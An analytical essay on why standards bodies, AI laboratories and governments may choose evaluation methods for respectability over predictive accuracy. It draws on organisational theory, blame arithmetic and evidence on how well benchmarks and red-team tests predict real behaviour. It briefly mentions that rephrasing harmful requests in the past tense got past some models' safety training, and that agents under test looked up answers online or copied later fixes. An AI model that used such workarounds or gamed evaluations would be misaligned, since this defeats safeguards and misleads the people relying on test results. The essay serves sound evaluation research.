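# Respectability and accuracy in how institutions choose AI evaluation methods

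## The four methods and the claim about why they are adopted

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems, and of the organisations that build them, to find out what the systems can do and what harm they may cause. Four methods are common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its faults early. A forecasting panel gives probabilities for stated future events, which are later scored against what happened. In an audit, an outside party examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and writes a report. Standards bodies, AI laboratories and governments use these methods to very different degrees when they decide which systems to release, buy or regulate.

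Critics often charge that these institutions choose a method because it is easy to read, legally comfortable and safe for their reputation, and give little weight to how well it predicts what a system will do. The complaint predates today's AI. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson discussed the observation that corporations and governments spend heavily on forecasts and almost nothing on checking them. He added that his own attempts to sell prediction markets to firms supported it. Hanson is not the best source on why firms declined, since he was the one selling, but the charge is specific enough to test against evidence.

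### What each method produces

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community shares in order to compare models. One task mentioned in *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tools for lawyers, is judging whether the clauses of a lease are enforceable. To build a benchmark for this task, one would collect clauses, have lawyers mark the right answer to each, give every system the same clauses and report the share each gets right as its score. Developers run benchmarks throughout development because the feedback is quick, and they advertise the good results. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulators also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". A benchmark score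 depends on the testers' choices as well as on the model. Guha and colleagues recall that Google once placed its Gemini model above OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known test by using non-standard prompting, and that the order reversed when both models were tested under the same conditions.

Red-teaming produces a list of faults. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developer. In one case that OpenAI reported, a US government team found a way past the security protections of an OpenAI product and told the company, which fixed the fault within one business day. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says this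 work serves governments that want to understand the risks and developers that want to strengthen their systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that people use the term for all AI testing when red-teaming is only one phase of it, so a legal duty to "red-team" could mean almost anything. The list shows that a failure is possible but not how often users will meet it, and a short list may reflect either a safe system or a careless search.

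A forecasting panel gives its answer as a probability. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record at prediction) estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. In prediction markets, participants trade contracts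 that pay out if an event occurs, and the price gives a probability. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all experimented with internal markets, according to the magazine Asterisk, though all the trials were small.

Audits end in a report, usually with a finding on whether the subject meets a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which examined COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. Companies also run internal audits with their own staff, but outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to trust them. The charge concerns audits by outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing more strictly for the companies that build the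 most capable models, requiring that the auditor have deep and secure access to non-public information. They expect investors, insurers, business customers and governments to rely on the reports.

### Accuracy and respectability

Predictive validity, or accuracy for short, is how well an evaluation's result predicts behaviour or harm after release. It can be measured, at least for common failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it at OpenAI for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They took users' real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often the replies showed each of twenty kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed these predicted rates before seeing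 the actual ones, which they got by running the same graders on real traffic after release. They measured the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. In the category with the largest error, they had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Construct validity, a separate matter, is whether a test measures the quality it is named for. The lease benchmark might measure legal judgement very well and still provide little evidence of how a tool treats a frightened tenant who leaves out half the facts.

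Evaluation methods are hard to judge by their accuracy for two reasons. First, if red-teamers find a fault and the developer fixes it, the harm they warned of never happens, so their warning looks like a false alarm to anyone who only counts harms. Second, if a panel estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, no single release can show whether the estimate was right.

Respectability is the standing that lets an institution use a method without having to defend the choice. One part is legibility, meaning how easily outsiders such as officials, judges and journalists can read a result and compare it with others. A percentage is more legible than a forty-page account of how an attack unfolded. Another part is legal comfort, the protection a method gives in law. Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits of audits, because the standard of care for using advanced AI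 is unsettled and a company that followed a recognised assessment practice can show in advance that it acted reasonably. Red-teaming may instead weaken a developer's legal position, since it leaves a written record of faults the developer knew about.

The remaining part, reputational safety, is how little blame falls on the person who chose the method if its verdict proves wrong. For example, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how credit rating agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, and investors relied on those ratings. A fund manager who lost money that way could at least point out that other investors had relied on the same ratings.

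Guha and colleagues use "legible" in another sense. They call a field of products legible if the public can find benchmark information about the systems in common use, and they find legal AI illegible because vendors publish so little. Legibility as a part of respectability is a property of a single result. For example, they describe a vendor called Paxton AI, which announced that its tool had scored above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". That result is legible in the second sense, because any journalist can read the number. But the task was so easy that very crude word-counting models come close to a perfect score on it, and the announcement did almost nothing to make the field legible. A more legible field would help buyers find accurate tools, while the charge concerns an excess of legible results without accuracy behind them.

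### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from citing an evaluation result to letting it block a decision, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other. Citation is the weakest form, since it takes little effort and doesn't commit the developer to anything. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks, frequently refer to benchmarks and findings from third parties.

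A method reaches the next level when people consult its results in making decisions. Brundage and colleagues also report that British and American government testers found safety issues in unreleased models, and that the developers addressed these issues before release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the faults, fixes them and checks the fixes.

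Institutions may also adopt a method because the law requires it. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law Illinois passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. California's law of September 2026 sets out how an organisation can earn official designation as an evaluator, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. A required method may still change nothing if producing a report is enough to satisfy the law.

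At the highest level, a result can stop a release. The AI Act provides for this in some areas. Verma and colleagues give the example of biometric systems such as facial recognition, which an independent body must assess before they go on the European market. For general-purpose models, this power lies mostly in the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute could ask in a survey when a government would first use it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the order as a first use because the models had already been released.

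### The claim, premise by premise

The claim assumes that the methods differ in accuracy, but their accuracy is hard to compare because they answer different questions. A score ranks systems, a list of faults shows what can go wrong, and an audit checks conformity with a standard. Only the forecasting panel states a probability that anyone can score directly for accuracy. A fair comparison therefore needs two methods aimed at the same outcome, such as two safety tests that are both meant to show how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice. There is reason to expect differences in accuracy, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

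The claim also requires that institutions could know about the differences, either from published figures or by obtaining the figures at reasonable expense. This is the premise most open to doubt. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess, and not only on wide use or professional acceptance. But they also say that the standards and institutions for establishing such validity do not exist yet, so officials may lack the figures they are accused of ignoring.

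The third premise is that adoption does not follow accuracy, so better predictors are no more likely to be in use than worse ones. This could be true of press releases but not of launch decisions, because laboratories might cite whichever tests make them look good and still consult the most accurate one they have before a launch.

The last part of the claim is that respectability causes adoption. Read strictly, this means that more institutions should take up a method if it gains legal standing while its accuracy stays the same, and that few should respond if its accuracy improves while its standing stays the same. A correlation between respectability and use would not establish this, because a method can earn its standing by being accurate for a long time. In that case, accuracy drives adoption by making the method respectable.

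### Rival explanations

Cost is the simplest alternative explanation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. If cost drives the choice, institutions with more money should choose differently. Cost cannot be the full explanation, because companies also spend heavily on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for the computing behind one high score.

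An evaluator's choice of method may also depend on what developers allow. Anyone with an account can run a public benchmark on a released model, but testing before release requires the developer's consent, which can be withdrawn. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. An evaluator without this access has to use weaker methods, whatever it thinks of them, and anyone surveying its practice would mistake its lack of access for a preference. The motive to explain is then the developer's, because the developer decides who gets access.

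There are two further explanations: an institution may not know about accuracy figures that exist, or there may be no figures at all. Publicizing the figures would fix the first problem, but the second requires new measurement. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) supports the second explanation, finding that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes the scores are supposed to represent. Outsiders could do some of this work. Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's private logs, but they also tried their method on a public collection of chats and got weaker but still informative predictions. Few outsiders have done this, possibly out of indifference to accuracy, so the lack of data excuses an individual official more than it excuses the system.

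An accurate answer may also be irrelevant to the decision at hand. Information is useful to a decision-maker to the extent that it could change what they do. A 50% chance of a government restriction by 2030 might matter a good deal to an investor, but an engineer deciding this week whether a model is fit to ship gets more from a list of fixable faults, even if the list can't be used to predict overall rates of harm.

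The rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the claim is that institutions legitimately need evidence people can contest. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that reasons, review and recourse would still matter even if systems were reliable, because a decision's legitimacy depends on more than whether it is correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds. A company refused a licence because of a market price has no reasons to dispute, whereas it could challenge an audit report and the attached evidence in court. On this view, an agency may be doing its job when it chooses a method that predicts less well but produces evidence people can contest.

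The trouble is that a readable result and a paper trail serve both contestability, which protects the people affected by the decision, and respectability, which protects the person who chose the method. Contestability requires the traceable record that Kalkar and colleagues ask for, which links each finding to the evidence and to the exact system tested. A certificate is often enough for respectability, even if nobody outside can inspect its basis.

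### What would count against the claim

The claim would fail if comparable methods were about equally accurate, or if no institution could have known which was more accurate. In either case, choosing the respectable one would be a harmless way to break the tie.

The more telling test is whether an institution will switch to a more accurate method. Suppose it learns that its familiar method predicts badly and that a less familiar one does better on the same question. The less familiar method costs about the same, access to it is assured, and its reasoning is open to challenge. If the institution switches before any law or professional norm changes, accuracy drove the decision and the claim is wrong about that institution. If it keeps the familiar method, every rival explanation has been ruled out and the claim stands.

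Real cases are seldom so clear. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government scheme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, to get more rigorous results than public benchmarks give. The scheme is some evidence against the claim, because it suggests that an institution chose a method for its accuracy. But NIST's name also makes the test respectable, and hidden questions remove only one source of error, memorised answers. They don't show that the scores predict behaviour after release. Stronger evidence would be a developer holding back a finished model because of a forecast from a method that had a good record but no legal standing and no name that a journalist would recognise.

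## Theories of why organisations prefer accepted methods to accurate ones

Decades before AI evaluation existed as a field, social scientists gave reasons to expect the pattern that critics now see in it. The six most relevant theories come from sociology, history, accounting and economics. All allow that an organisation may adopt a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but they disagree about those reasons, and so about what an observer of AI laboratories and governments should expect to find.

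### Methods kept for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that many of an organisation's departments, programmes and procedures survive because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as things a proper organisation has. The usual explanation was that these structures coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such structures "myths", meaning that people take the structures' effectiveness for granted, whatever the results.

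One of their examples is an evaluation method, econometric analysis. A firm that employs economists to produce these analyses reassures its investors and customers, even if nobody reads, understands or believes them. If a plan then fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure, which gives them reputational safety whether or not the analyses were any good.

An organisation in this position has a reason not to look closely at its results, since they might show that the structure does not work. Meyer and Rowan call the usual response "decoupling", in which the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from its daily work and avoids measuring outcomes. They wrote that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this, accepting credentials at face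 value because that is more stable than inspection.

An AI laboratory that behaved this way would publish long safety evaluations, give them little influence over its release decisions, and take no interest in whether they had predicted anything. Its methods would be often cited but rarely used where a result could stop a release. The study by Williams and colleagues is evidence against part of this account, because OpenAI checked its own predictions and published even the large errors. This is only one study at one company, but decoupled organisations would be expected to avoid that kind of check.

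The theory applies less where customers can easily judge a product, because there Meyer and Rowan expect efficiency to decide who succeeds. Buyers and governments can inspect a car, for instance, and a lawsuit can discredit a car far more easily than it can discredit a high-school graduate. A coding model is similar to a car, because a programmer can find out within a day whether it is useful. It is much harder for a customer to see whether a model resists rare and serious misuse. The theory therefore implies that legitimacy matters more in choosing safety evaluations than in choosing capability tests, and evidence about one choice does not carry over to the other.

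Meyer and Rowan also suggested an experiment to test whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. A version for AI would show insurers two developers that differ only in that one holds a certificate with no known predictive value. If insurers offered that developer a lower premium, respectability would have had an effect separate from accuracy.

### How a method spreads and becomes law

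*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from whoever controls the money. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members take the same habits from one employer to the next. These pressures can help explain why a whole industry settles on the same method, which a wish for legitimacy does not explain.

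The two sociologists saw these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. According to Harrison (2024) in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, the station had lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration and had reason not to annoy its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, and management consultants advised a more top-down organisation, which would make the station seem modern. The station came to look like any other broadcaster.

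The timing of adoption would show which pressure is at work in AI. Under coercive pressure, laboratories adopt a method soon after a law or a large customer requires it. Under mimetic pressure, they adopt it after a prominent competitor does. Under normative pressure, they adopt it after hiring people who favour it, many of whom have worked at other laboratories or testing organisations. Imitation is the hardest to interpret. A small developer that copies a large one's tests may be following fashion, or it may reasonably assume that the large one has checked their accuracy. Its response when the tests turn out to predict badly would help to distinguish these explanations.

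In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history, Powell (2023) confines the theory to settings where competition does not select strongly on performance. The theory may still apply to AI developers' safety tests, because although developers compete fiercely, customers choose models for what they can do and what they cost, and hardly ever for whether their safety tests were accurate. Powell also concedes that the theory needs an account of how organisations abandon an established practice, and he asks what happens when the pressures conflict. They may well conflict inside an AI company, for example when a researcher wants red-teamers to write everything down and a lawyer prefers that they don't.

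The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, described how employers shape the law that puts coercive pressure on them. A statute forbids discrimination but does not spell out what an employer must do to comply. Employers write anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers recommend these to other employers. Eventually the procedures become so common that judges treat their existence as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they prevent any discrimination. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Meyer and Rowan had earlier noticed that car makers try to shape both the legal standards for cars and the rules judges use to decide whether a manufacturer is liable.

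AI law leaves plenty of room for a testing method to become popular first and gain legal standing later. If a statute requires "reasonable care" or "appropriate testing", developers can point to whatever testing they already do, and a judge with no other standard may accept it. New York City's bias audits are one place to look for this sequence. It would make it harder to test whether organisations choose methods for their legal standing, because legal standing gained later cannot explain a method's early popularity unless early adopters expected courts to accept it eventually.

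### Distrust, numbers and audits

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation for why the accepted method is so often a number, which he restates in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He argues that officials and professions turn to explicit quantitative rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. If a decision follows from a calculation, the official appears not to have decided anything. Trusted groups can keep their discretion, so heavy reliance on standard numbers is a sign of a weak position.

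Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. In 1936 a flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from canals and public dams, sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps then had a worse fight with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them should build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the answer depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through flood control or through irrigation. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results, and the dispute lasted more than ten years. The government then moved towards uniform methods, which reduced both agencies' independence. In Porter's account, the pressure came from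 rivals who could embarrass the Corps, and nobody compared old estimates with what finished dams had delivered.

By this reasoning, a new AI testing agency with powerful critics should favour benchmarks with fixed scoring rules, while senior researchers inside a laboratory, whose colleagues trust them, can act on an impression formed while red-teaming. Countries should differ too. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing the book in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("In Numbers We Trust"), contrasts the British habit of regulating through private understandings with the open, quantitative and adversarial American style. In Victorian England, accountants and actuaries persuaded the government not to impose standard accounts on insurance firms, even after serious scandals. Ravetz finds flaws in both styles, and blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on complacent officials who had not even set up a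 database of affected herds. The national contrast applies only loosely to AI evaluation, since American government testers red-team unreleased models much as British ones do.

Numbers chosen for their standing may also become less accurate because of that standing. In the blog post *The Quantification Trap*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) argues that figures begin as a way to simplify communication, then acquire authority, and finally become targets that people try to maximise. Officials could, for example, pick a benchmark because critics cannot easily dispute it. Developers would then train their models to do well on it, and the score would gradually come to measure little besides performance on the benchmark itself.

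Michael Power's theory of auditing also starts from distrust, but it concerns what happens inside the inspected organisation. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that audits are poorly suited to meeting them. According to a summary from the LSE, where Power is a professor of accounting, governments had moved from direct control to supervision through regulators and organisations' own internal controls, and organisations then introduced quantitative measures to give inspectors something to inspect. Verma and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI, quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable".

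Suppose an auditor cannot directly observe whether a model is safe. The auditor asks for records, the developer sets up a system to produce them, and the auditor confirms that the system exists and that staff follow it. Over time the developer learns to work in ways that leave good records. Verma and colleagues list both document checks and tests among the tasks of an outside body assessing a system under the EU's AI Act. If Power is right, the document checks will tend to displace the tests, because paperwork is easier to inspect than behaviour. Critics have questioned the mechanism that makes such effects last. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) replies with a model in which the audit trail itself helps to form the organisation. On this model, changes in what AI developers record are at least as informative as the auditors' conclusions.

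### Buyers who want status

In his Cato Unbound essay, Robin Hanson argues that organisations pass over more accurate forecasting methods because forecasts also serve other purposes. He reports that the firms he approached about prediction markets usually did not doubt that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but were not interested in them. People who quote a famous pundit or hire a distinguished professor gain from the association, whether or not the forecast comes true. Managers need to look impressive in order to lead, and a scored record of their predictions could make them look less so. Project leaders also have reason to be cautious, because people look for scapegoats when a project fails, and a record of respected colleagues' doubts makes scapegoats easier to find. Accurate forecasts may also reduce effort, since teams often work hardest when they think a deadline is neither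 safe nor hopeless.

Hanson (1990) made a related complaint about universities much earlier, in *Could Gambling Save Science*. He argued that academics advance more by telling a good story than by being right, except in the most experimental fields, where feedback is direct and frequent. Meyer and Rowan make a similar exception for products that customers can judge.

For AI evaluation, the theory implies that the evaluator's prestige should matter more than the type of method. A laboratory would rather announce a review by a famous scientist than one by an anonymous panel with a better record. Publishing accuracy scores would do little to change this unless people lost standing for ignoring them. Cato Unbound published an analogy with punctuality: owning a clock is not enough to make people punctual, and in some cultures they arrive on time because others remember and think less of those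 who are late.

This theory is weakest in assuming that buyers believe the accuracy claims. In a later blog post, *Treat Info Institutions Alike*, Hanson asserts that prediction markets have consistently beaten other sources on the same topics, but he gives no figures there. A firm that listened politely to his sales pitch may have been unconvinced. A better test would be an institution that ran its own market and could see the results, as US intelligence agencies did.

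In the blog post *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?*, Anthony Aguirre of the forecasting site Metaculus suggests that typical decision-makers want to know what will happen and have little use for odds of 70 to 30. He considers this not wholly irrational, because it is hard to know whether to trust such a number without a solid model behind it. A reader of the post replied that new techniques always spread slowly, citing poll aggregation, which started in 2002 and became widespread only around 2012. The reader added that nobody wants to have argued for a new method over a proven one and then seen it fail.

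### The arithmetic of blame

Fear of blame can lead an official to choose the less accurate method even when everyone knows which one is better. In a hypothetical example, an official has to choose between an unfamiliar method that gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time and a standard one that is wrong 30% of the time. When the unfamiliar method errs, people ask why the official trusted it, and the official suffers 10 units of blame. When the standard method errs, the official can say that everyone uses it, and suffers only 5. On average, the official suffers 2 units of blame per verdict with the unfamiliar method and 1.5 with the standard one, so the less accurate method is safer for the official.

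Expected blame is the error rate multiplied by the blame per error. It is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for the unfamiliar method and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the standard one. An official who wants to avoid blame picks the standard method, and the public gets 30 errors in every 100 decisions instead of 20.

To state the condition in general, let the unfamiliar method have error rate *e* and blame per error *b*, and let the standard method have *E* and *B*. The official chooses the standard method when *E* × *B* is less than *e* × *b*, which is the same as

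*b* / *B* > *E* / *e*

An organisation prefers the less accurate method when the ratio of blame is larger than the ratio of errors. Here the blame ratio is 2 and the error ratio is 1.5.

Under the formula, if blame is fixed, the official would switch only once the unfamiliar method's error rate fell below 15%, half that of its rival. If the error rates are fixed, the official would switch once the blame for the unfamiliar method fell below 7.5, which an endorsement from a regulator might achieve. The charge describes the second case, but the first shows that accuracy still matters. Improvements in accuracy have no effect until they are large enough, so an observer who saw only small ones might wrongly conclude that the official did not care about accuracy.

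An institution may also suffer directly from errors. Suppose each wrong verdict does it an extra *c* units of harm, whichever method it used. The standard method is now better for the institution only if *E* × (*B* + *c*) is less than *e* × (*b* + *c*), which with these numbers requires *c* to be below 5. A laboratory that loses customers whenever a test gives a wrong verdict should choose the accurate test, while a regulator that bears none of the harm has only blame to consider.

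Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the error. If each discovered error brings 10 units of blame under either method, but only half of the standard method's errors are ever discovered, its expected blame is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, the same as before. This could put cautious officials off forecasting panels in particular, because anyone can score a forecast but few people will trace a harm back to a misleading benchmark.

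### The case for checkable procedure

There are good public reasons to prefer a method that others can check, repeat and appeal against, even though the calculation makes the official look selfish. Porter illustrates one with income tax. A country could replace its tax code with experts who decide what each person ought to pay, and he grants that they might do better than the rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Hardly anyone would want such a system, even if it were more accurate on average.

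*A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (Recht, 2025) gives a more exact version of this argument, applied to statistics. It treats statistical tests as rules, fixed before anyone collects the data, for what people will do afterwards. Recht calls this "ex ante policy". Critics often judge the tests by a different purpose, finding the truth, and call them poor at it. For example, a regulator and a developer might agree not to release a model if it gives dangerous instructions in more than 1% of test conversations. Neither side can move the threshold after seeing the result, and a third party can rerun the test. The regulator and developer can then act on the result without settling how dangerous the model really is.

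Appeals can also improve accuracy. In the example above, the standard method is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose it leaves evidence people can challenge and the unfamiliar method does not. If appeals correct more than a third of the standard method's errors and add no new ones, its final error rate falls below 20%, making it the more accurate choice even though its first verdicts are wrong more often.

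A fixed procedure is also harder to influence than expert judgment. Experts who judged well when little was at stake may judge differently when a company's largest product depends on their verdict. This protection is incomplete. In tax, accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new rules to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new rules.

In AI safety, however, most appeals are against false alarms. A developer will challenge a test that wrongly blocks its model, but it has no reason to complain if a test wrongly clears a dangerous one, and the people at risk may never learn that a test took place. Suppose that half of each method's errors are false alarms and half are false clearances, and that appeals correct every false alarm from the standard method. The standard method is then left with 15 errors per 100 verdicts, fewer than the unfamiliar method's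 20. But all 15 are dangerous models wrongly cleared, while the unfamiliar method wrongly clears only 10.

The fairness defence also does not excuse an institution from tracking its accuracy. Outsiders may find it hard to argue with a forecasting panel's reasons, but they can easily check its record. An agency could decide individual cases by a procedure open to appeal and still publish how often its verdicts proved right. If it refuses, or if nobody outside can use the appeal, fairness is no longer a good explanation for its choice of method. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether organisations that keep up appearances serve society worse overall, because a shared commitment to the accepted forms can lead people to act in good faith and make things work.

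### Where the predictions differ

Much of what AI laboratories do would fit several of these explanations. A developer that publishes benchmark scores soon after a rival may be copying the rival, seeking legitimacy or answering critics. The explanations differ more clearly on what would lead organisations to adopt a method whose accuracy had not changed, and on what evidence would count against each explanation.

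| Explanation | What brings a method into use | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Law, professions or public opinion come to expect it | Organisations check its results against outcomes and act on what they find |
| DiMaggio and Powell | A regulator demands it, a leading rival uses it or new staff bring it with them | Organisations under the same pressures keep using different methods |
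| Edelman | Firms adopt it first and courts accept it later | Judges ask whether it works before giving credit for it |
| Porter | Outsiders attack the officials' discretion | Officials under attack keep relying on judgement |
| Power | It produces records that auditors can inspect | Auditors test behaviour directly, and record-keeping stays as it was |
| Hanson in Cato Unbound | A prestigious person or body offers it | Buyers leave a famous evaluator for an obscure one with a better record |
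| Checkable procedure | People affected can examine and appeal its results | Institutions keep it even where nobody outside can do either |

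## How well benchmarks and red-teaming predict what models do after release

The theories above explain why an institution might keep a method that predicts badly, but they don't show that benchmarks or red-teaming do. The evidence on that point is thin and mostly recent. Some of it concerns how researchers build benchmarks, and some is arithmetic about how much a given number of test prompts can prove. Direct comparisons between safety tests and a model's later behaviour are much rarer, and OpenAI published its detailed comparison only in July 2026.

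### What benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with about 46,000 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed the set using keywords and a language model, and gave the remaining articles to 29 experts. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the quality its designers wanted to measure, the task they used to measure it, how they scored the answers and what they concluded from the scores. In GSM8K, for example, the quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

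Most of the articles (78%) defined the quality being measured, but the experts considered nearly half of these definitions contested. Benchmarks for alignment, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often relied on contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% came with a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty, so readers of the others had little way to tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

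The choice of questions can mislead even when each question is sound. AIME, a school mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a model's score on such problems would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

These findings concern construct validity, and about 53% of the articles offered some evidence of it. A benchmark with a muddled definition may still predict behaviour well. About prediction itself, the closest evidence in the review is that 31% of the articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting. The experts' coding was also somewhat subjective. When two of them read the same article, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The review covered conference papers, so its findings don't apply to the private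 tests that laboratories run before a release.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in the real world an "evaluation gap". It attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, and partly to real use being too varied for anyone to anticipate fully. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training.

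Bengio and colleagues' strongest evidence is a study in which researchers further trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no warning. They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That is weaker evidence, because even an excellent model would make some mistakes in so many conversations.

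Scores can be too high or too low for agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did during tests. Some agents had found the answers on the internet or copied a repair from a later version of the software they were supposed to fix. Others failed because a tool did not work or the scoring program had a bug. On a test of airline customer service, faults in the tasks led evaluators to understate the agents' consistency by nearly 50%. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a popular coding benchmark. An institution therefore can't correct scores by assuming that each one is a little too high, even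 though developers who tune their models to a leaderboard do push scores up.

### What a clean result proves

Models often produce nothing harmful in safety tests. How reassuring that is depends on how many prompts the evaluators tried and how often a dangerous model would produce the harm. Kaur (2026) works out this relationship in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Suppose that a model is either risky, giving a harmful reply to a fraction p_u of prompts, or acceptable, with a lower fraction p_s. A model with harm rate p gives a harmless reply to one prompt with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, it gives harmless replies to all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under the two hypotheses:

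Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a risky model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000, the risky model would get through all 520 without a harmful reply 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Someone who initially thought a model was equally likely to be either would, after a clean result, lower the chance that it is risky only from 50% to about 44%, so the result gives little reason to release it.

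The same test is much more informative about common harms. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts an evaluator needs for various harm rates, always assuming that the acceptable model's rate is half the risky model's.

| Harm rate of the risky model | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to divide the odds by 10 | Prompts to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
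| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

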